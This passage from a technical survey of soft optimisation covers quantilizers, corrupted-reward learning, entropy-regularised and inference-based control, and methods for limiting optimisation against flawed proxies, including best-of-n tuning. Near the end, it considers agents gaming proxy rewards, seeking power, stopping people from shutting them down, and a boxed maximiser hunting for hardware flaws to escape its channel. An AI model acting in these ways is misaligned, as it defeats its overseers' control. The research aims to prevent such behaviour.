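This is Taylor's minimax formula with visits to states in place of actions. If the agent could divide its visits among states however it liked, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But it can only choose divisions that some policy can produce, so there is generally no simple rule for sampling from the top fraction.

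Kosoy proved that the policy needs no memory of earlier states if later rewards lose value at a constant rate. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomise and can depend on the agent's starting state.

To calculate the guaranteed value, one can solve the opponent's problem. The opponent chooses errors c(s), and the agent's best achievable value from each state is W(s). The algorithm minimises the starting value subject to

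W(s) ≥ (1 − γ)[U(s) − c(s)] + γE[W(s′)] for every action, and Σ Z₀(s)c(s) ≤ k,

where γ is the discount factor and s′ the next state. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Kosoy's method then finds a policy by testing how far it can raise the minimum probability of each action without lowering the guaranteed value.

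Counting visits can change how cautious the agent should be. Suppose the exploit crashes the market permanently, so that every later step also scores 10 on the proxy and is worth −20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference spends 9.1% of its discounted time in the crash, so its average error is 2.73 instead of 0.03. At k = 2.73, the quantilal policy is the reference, because any gain in score would be smaller than the added worst-case loss. Avoiding the exploit would be better, but the method has no information about which state the proxy overrates.

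The assumption about costs is still additive, since each state has its own error. Whether this assumption covers the share-trading case depends on what counts as a state. If a state records only the latest trade, no state corresponds to the finished program. If it records the whole file, the opponent can put the error on the file that contains the program, and the limit applies to that file. But there are then more than 2^1,000,000 states, so even an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states would take too long to run. The algorithm also requires a model of how the world works, and Kosoy left the problem of learning that model to future work.

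### Drawing reward from many states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* addresses sequences of decisions under a different assumption, that only a limited number of states have a false reward. Some such limit is necessary. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every world has a counterpart in which good states are bad and bad states are good, but the agent observes the same rewards. Every agent's worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best possible policy) is then at least half that of the worst agent.

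The simplest quantilising agent picks a high-reward state and stays there, which most tasks don't allow. Picking at random from the high-scoring policies instead may not keep the agent out of a corrupt state, because many of those policies may reach the same one by different routes.

Everitt and colleagues therefore group states into sets that don't overlap and give each set a policy. If a set has m states, each of them contributes at least δ/m to the policy's average observed reward, so that average is at least δ. The agent chooses the sets to cover as many states as possible, picks one covered state at random and follows the policy for its set.

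Suppose the sets cover n states, of which b are corrupt and worth nothing. A policy whose set of m states has j corrupt ones still gets a true average of at least δ(1 − j/m). The agent chooses that policy with probability m/n, so adding up over all the policies gives a true average of at least

δ(1 − b/n).

Since no reward exceeds 1, the average regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − b/n). If the sets cover 40 states, one of which is corrupt, and δ = 0.5, the guaranteed average reward is about 0.49.

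The bound is often weak. An agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewards gets little from any one state, so δ has to be small. The agent also has to estimate the value of every policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge is impractical. And because the agent learns by trying everything, the method offers no protection if one visit to a bad state does permanent harm.

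The grid experiments tested only the simple agent. With four goal tiles and δ = 0.8, its average observed reward was 0.92, about the same as Q-learning's, but its true reward was much higher.

The same version did badly with one goal tile, although 0.8 is the theoretically recommended threshold when one tile in 25 is corrupt. The theory guarantees 0.64 only if at least five tiles are truly worth 0.8 or more, and even the grid with four goal tiles fell just short of this condition.

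### Entropy over actions and entropy over histories

Entropy-regularised agents have a different problem over time. Entropy can measure how varied an agent's actions are or how varied its whole history is, and the two differ when the world is random. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a history of states S and actions A, leaving out discounting, as

H(history) = Σ H(Sₜ|Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁) + Σ H(Aₜ|Sₜ).

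The first sum is the unpredictability of the world, and the second, called causal entropy, is the randomness of the agent's own choices. An agent that maximises the total has a reason to take actions with unpredictable results, which may be risky.

Suppose one action has a certain result and another has four equally likely results, all with the same reward. An agent that maximises reward plus causal entropy takes each action half the time, while one that maximises reward plus the entropy of the history takes the unpredictable action 80% of the time. For the second agent to choose both actions equally often at τ = 1, the reward for the predictable action would have to be ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher.

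### Optimism about luck

A related problem can arise when researchers treat control as a problem of inference, as Levine (2018) does in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. The method supposes that each step is "optimal" with probability exp(r), where r is its reward, shifted so that it is never positive. One then asks which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal. If actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a history is proportional to

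(probability of its random events) × exp(total reward).

In a world without randomness, this gives the entropy-regularised policy at τ = 1. In a random world, it gives an action the value

r + ln E[exp(W(s′))],

where W(s′) is the value of the next state. The ordinary formula would use E[W(s′)]. The exponential lets one very good outcome outweigh many bad ones, so the agent takes risks as if it could influence its luck.

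Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can take a safe path to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100, so its expected reward is −49.5. Under the inference formula, the shortcut's value is 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31. Without discounting, the agent then takes the shortcut a third of the time, for an average reward of −15.8. With the ordinary formula, the agent would take it about once in 10²² tries.

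This optimism makes over-commitment worse. Suppose an action has one chance in a thousand of scoring 10 on the proxy and otherwise scores 0. Its average score is 0.01, but the inference formula gives it a value of 3.14, more than plan 3's certain score of 3.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of random events as well as actions. In the shortcut example, it raises the probability that the shortcut worked to nearly one.

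Levine corrects this by fixing the world's probabilities and letting only the policy change. The agent looks for the policy whose histories have the smallest KL divergence from the inferred ones. The world's probabilities cancel out, leaving the sum of expected rewards and the entropy of the agent's actions. This restores the ordinary average of W(s′).

The problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a single response, because each token simply extends the text. It therefore doesn't affect Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation in that case. In a conversation, however, the user's replies are random given the text so far, and exact inference would assume favourable ones.

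### Maximum causal entropy

The same distinction matters when an observer infers a person's goals from their behaviour. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proposes maximising only the entropy of each action given what the person had seen by then. The chosen policy must match the average features of the person's behaviour, and the observer takes as given the probabilities of how the world responds to each action.

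The solution is a softmax policy, calculated backwards from the last step. The calculation uses the ordinary average of the next state's value, so it avoids the optimism about luck. Replacing the softmax with a maximum gives the standard algorithm for optimal control.

Ziebart and colleagues also extend Grünwald and Dawid's forecasting game to sequences. If a forecaster predicts each action using only what has already happened, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss. As in the original game, the guarantee covers predictions, not the pursuit of a faulty proxy.

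*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) argues that the principle needs further causal arguments to justify it. There is also a practical reason to prefer it, because maximising causal entropy can be made convex, while *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) notes that maximising the entropy of whole histories is a nonconvex problem, which is generally hard to solve. Researchers still use the principle. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, applies it to tasks with no end by averaging the entropy per step.

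Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal-entropy method on a simulated helicopter that was supposed to hover. They generated five imperfect demonstrations of 100 steps each, inferred a cost function from them and built the best controller for that cost. A rival method did poorly because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal. The causal-entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost. Theory guarantees this result in this setting if the true cost is quadratic and the model of the helicopter is right.

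## How much optimisation should be allowed?

To decide how hard an agent should optimise, the designer needs to know something about the proxy's errors, as well as the proxy score and the reference distribution. Each method of setting the limit requires different knowledge.

### Why someone has to choose

In maximum-entropy inference, the data determine the multiplier λ. Anyone who accepts that a die averages 4.5 spots gets λ = 0.371, and if the average is wrong, more rolls will show it. Data don't determine an agent's temperature τ in this way. A designer could require an average proxy score of 2.11 on the four plans, which would give τ = 2. But 2.11 would be a target the designer chose, not a measurement, so this would only replace one choice with another.

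For a quantilizer, the missing fact is k, the most by which the proxy overrates actions on average under the reference. The guaranteed value E_{π_q}[U] − k/q is highest when the score m at the cut-off satisfies

E_π₀[max(0, U − m)] = k.

The left side is the average amount by which scores exceed the cut-off, counting lower scores as zero. For the four plans it is 0.007 at m = 3 and 0.057 at m = 2. Any k between these values puts the cut-off between plans 2 and 3, which is why q = 0.05 was best for that range.

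Choosing τ requires much more knowledge. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the tilted policy has a true average of at least

τ ln E_π₀[exp(U/τ)] − τ ln E_π₀[exp(c/τ)].

At high temperatures, the guarantee is roughly the reference's true average plus [Var(U) − Var(c)]/(2τ). A small departure from the reference therefore improves the guarantee only if scores vary more than errors do. For the four plans, the variance is 0.40 for scores and 0.90 for errors, and no temperature gives a better guarantee than following the reference.

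### Selection in bits

Each halving of the reference distribution is one bit of selection, so a quantilizer uses log₂(1/q) bits. Jeremy Gillen notes in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that this matches Kosoy's proposed measure of intelligence, which is based on how few random policies do better than the agent. If the reference distribution describes human actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 is very roughly as capable as the best of a thousand people, though Gillen warns against trusting this comparison too much.

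The table assumes that proxy scores are normally distributed under the reference.

| q | Bits | Largest multiple of the reference's expected cost | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 20 | 2.06 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 3.37 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 4.95 |

Each extra bit of optimisation doubles the possible loss, while the score rises more and more slowly. For normally distributed scores, the cut-off rule allows 5.3 bits if k, the proxy's error on ordinary actions, is 1% of the scores' standard deviation, and 8.3 bits if k is 0.1%. Making the proxy ten times more accurate on these actions therefore justifies only about three more bits.

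### Is a quantilizer a maximiser with short outputs?

One argument against quantilizers is that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs as well, give or take a constant, as a perfect maximiser that can output only n bits, and people already distrust such maximisers.

Suppose strategies are written as computer programs and sampled at random in a way that favours short programs, so that any strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c) for some constant c. A quantilizer that uses n + c bits must then do at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.

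The other half of the argument uses a fixed list of strategies produced by a pseudo-random generator. About one in 2ⁿ is good enough for the quantilizer to choose, so the first such strategy should appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ places. Specifying its position takes about n bits, so a maximiser with slightly more than n bits of output can specify that strategy or a better one.

Even if a quantilizer and a maximiser behind a narrow channel achieve equivalent scores, they may not be equally safe, because safety also depends on how much harm their actions cause. The difference matters because researchers had already considered restricting an AI's outputs and found it unsatisfactory. If the maximiser chooses from a list of random draws from the reference, it is doing best-of-n sampling and has a similar bound on expected harm. With 4 bits, it chooses among 16 draws and takes the exploit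 1.6% of the time. If it can instead output any short program, it has no such bound, because a short program can describe something people almost never do.

The size of the constant matters too. If it is 20 bits, the two values of q can differ by a factor of a million, which makes the comparison useless at 4.3 bits.

The argument is strongest against a uniform reference. Nearly all random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so q would have to be tiny before the robot did anything useful. If the reference is instead people who operate the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 needs only 2 bits of optimisation to improve on them. Its output resembles that of a maximiser that can only choose which of four simulated people will act. That seems much safer than a maximiser that can write a long program, so the number of bits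 is informative only together with the reference.

The two designs may also differ internally. A maximiser behind a narrow channel has a reason to look for a way around it, such as a hardware flaw, while a program that only draws samples and ranks them does not search for one.

### Deriving the limit from tests of the proxy

Gillen objects that designers usually don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much, so he derives the limit on optimisation from how well the proxy predicts true values. His agent has a fixed probability distribution φ over the true value of each policy. The designer tests φ on labelled examples of ordinary behaviour that were not used in training, to obtain an upper bound B on φ's average logarithmic loss.

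This loss can be negative for continuous quantities, so Gillen adds a constant C that makes it at least zero. The quantilizer's cost bound then applies to it:

average loss on the chosen policies + C ≤ (B + C)/q.

If B + C is 0.5 and q is 0.05, the right-hand side is 10 nats. A loss of that size means that φ's density at the truth is about 22,000 times lower than at its peak. Lowering q therefore raises the expected score but also admits stranger possible true objectives. Gillen's agent considers every objective that satisfies the bound and chooses the policy with the best worst case, which determines how hard it optimises.

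A designer can estimate B, whereas k requires knowing the average error. But the estimate may be very loose without held-out data. Gillen cites a handwritten-digit classifier with an estimated error of 1.8% and a theoretical bound of about 16%. In his toy examples, he made up a bound more than ten times the actual loss. He had no fast way to do the calculation for a language model. The test also covers only ordinary behaviour, so if the labelled examples contain no exploit, they may make B look smaller than it is.

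### Stopping early

In 2023, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposed a rule for when to stop training. The paper represents a policy as a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward each correspond to a direction. To use the rule, the designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between these two directions.

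Training should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (size of the change in frequencies) < R sin θ,

where R is the fastest possible rate of gain. If θ is 30°, training stops when the rate falls below half of R. Beyond that point, some true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall.

The tests used small simulated environments and entropy-regularised policies with a gradually falling temperature, so choosing when to stop meant choosing τ. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. The rule prevented this in every case, but the agent lost 10% to 44% of the available reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any permitted reward would fall, even if most would still rise. If the designer underestimates θ, the result can be as bad as without the rule.

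The angle also gives rare actions as much weight as common ones. For the four plans, the angle is 164° because the exploit dominates both scores. The rule would then allow no optimisation, so the agent would choose uniformly, which is much worse than following the human reference.

### Tuning best-of-n and temperature

For the four plans, the true average under best-of-n sampling is

−20 + 23 × 0.999ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ.

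It peaks at 2.19 when n = 17, and from n = 75 it is below the reference's average.

HedgeTune, the method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looks for this peak using responses that have both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with softmax probabilities. The best temperature is the one at which a higher proxy rank no longer goes with a higher true reward among the responses the method returns. In one experiment, the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Once n reached about 50, tuning the temperature gave a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n did.

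The search relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as n grows. The paper states this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. For example, suppose the average true reward at proxy percentile u (from 0 to 1) is u − u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰. The true reward from best-of-n then peaks at n = 3, falls until n is about 170 and rises again. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more careful version, in which the curve for best-of-n has no more turns than the curve of true reward against proxy rank.

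A few labels aren't enough, because at n = 64 about half of the chosen responses come from the top 1% of the reference distribution. A fault there can ruin the results while barely affecting the reward model's average accuracy. A fault confined to the top thousandth has little effect until n approaches a thousand, unless the possible losses are very large. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a rising curve will keep rising beyond the largest n tested. For the four plans, a thousand labelled draws would have a 37% chance of missing the exploit, and the designer would then see no reason to limit n.

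Gui and colleagues use half of the labelled data to check whether the highest-ranked responses are worse than average and to choose a cap on n, then test the cap on the other half. In a maths experiment, hiding the question from one reward model lowered the best n from 64 to 4, and accuracy at n = 256 was 6 percentage points below its peak. On public data covering several tasks and reward models, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. Those data had only 32 responses per prompt, so failures at higher n would not have shown up.

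The right temperature depends on the type of error as well as its size. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* gave a robot's action checker three kinds of fault and tried several levels of sharpness for softmax selection, where a higher number means stronger pursuit of the score. With 75 candidates, these settings had the highest rates of safe task completion:

| Fault in the checker | Best sharpness tested | Safe completion | Always taking the top score |
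|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 16 | 53.0% | 48.7% |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 8 | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Noise in predicted positions | 2 | 45.8% | 44.5% |

Without any selection, the rate was 43.8%. A designer who didn't know which fault the checker had could not have chosen the best setting in advance.

### Is limited optimisation enough?

Some critics think maximisation is the wrong thing to worry about. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still expect people to shut it down, and stopping them may be the surest way to finish. If many of the plans that reach a goal involve gaining power, an agent that picks one at random will often seek power. Whether this applies to a quantilizer depends on its reference distribution. Plans to overpower people are very rare among human plans, but might not be among all the plans that work.

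A second objection is that an agent could build a maximiser to do its work, which would satisfy an agent that accepts any sufficiently good result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under its reference. If people would do this once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 does it at most once in 50,000. The reply is much weaker if the people in the reference routinely delegate work to optimising software. The cost bound still applies, but the reference's expected cost may already be high. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might create a maximiser, and his best guess at a remedy is to penalise policies that gain much more power than expected.

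Competition is harder to deal with. A commenter on Gillen's post worries that people will always be tempted to allow a little more optimisation, because each step does little damage until one goes too far. On the four plans, lowering q from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the proxy score but takes the true average below the reference's. Gillen answers that people may be less tempted to change a limit derived from evidence than one set by hand. He also expects the amount of over-optimisation to stay constant as proxies improve, because his method allows more optimisation only when the proxy is better. His method helps a developer who wants to be careful, but it doesn't stop a rival from ignoring the calculation.

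Defenders can reply that many useful tasks need few bits of selection. Gillen wants an assistant for AI alignment research that pursues specific tasks, such as running an experiment, which people already do with varying success. There is little evidence yet on how many bits such tasks need. In Carey's Hopper experiment, 6.6 bits clearly improved on imitating people, while 1 to 3.3 bits did not. A task that requires something people would do only once in a billion tries takes about 30 bits, which raises the cost bound to a billion times the reference's expected cost.

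### Aiming for a target instead

Aspiration-based designs give the agent a constraint to satisfy instead of a utility function to maximise. For example, the constraint might be that the expected value of some quantity equals a target. If the constraint were only that the expected value be at least the target, a maximiser would also satisfy it.

In the simplest version, the agent uses a model of the world to calculate the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each state. Any target between them is feasible. At each step, the agent picks one action that aims at or below the target and another that aims at or above it, then chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal the target. It then sets a new target for the next state. If a shopper can buy three or six apples and the target is four, the agent buys three with probability 2/3 and six with probability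 1/3. If the world model is correct, the expected total equals the target.

Meeting the target on average isn't safe in itself. An agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. This approach therefore favours safer policies among those that meet the target, for example ones that change the world less, gain less power or have less variable results.

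The four plans show how much that second step matters. An agent with a target proxy score of 2.5 could choose plans 2 and 3 with equal probability, for an average true value of 2.5. It could also choose plan 1 five times out of six and the exploit otherwise, for an average true value of −2.5. Minimising the variance of the proxy score selects the first option. But if the target were 10, only the exploit would meet it, so the designer still has to decide how high to set the target. A target in apples or degrees may be easier to judge than a value of q or τ, but the designer still needs to know what the agent might do to reach it to tell whether it is safe.
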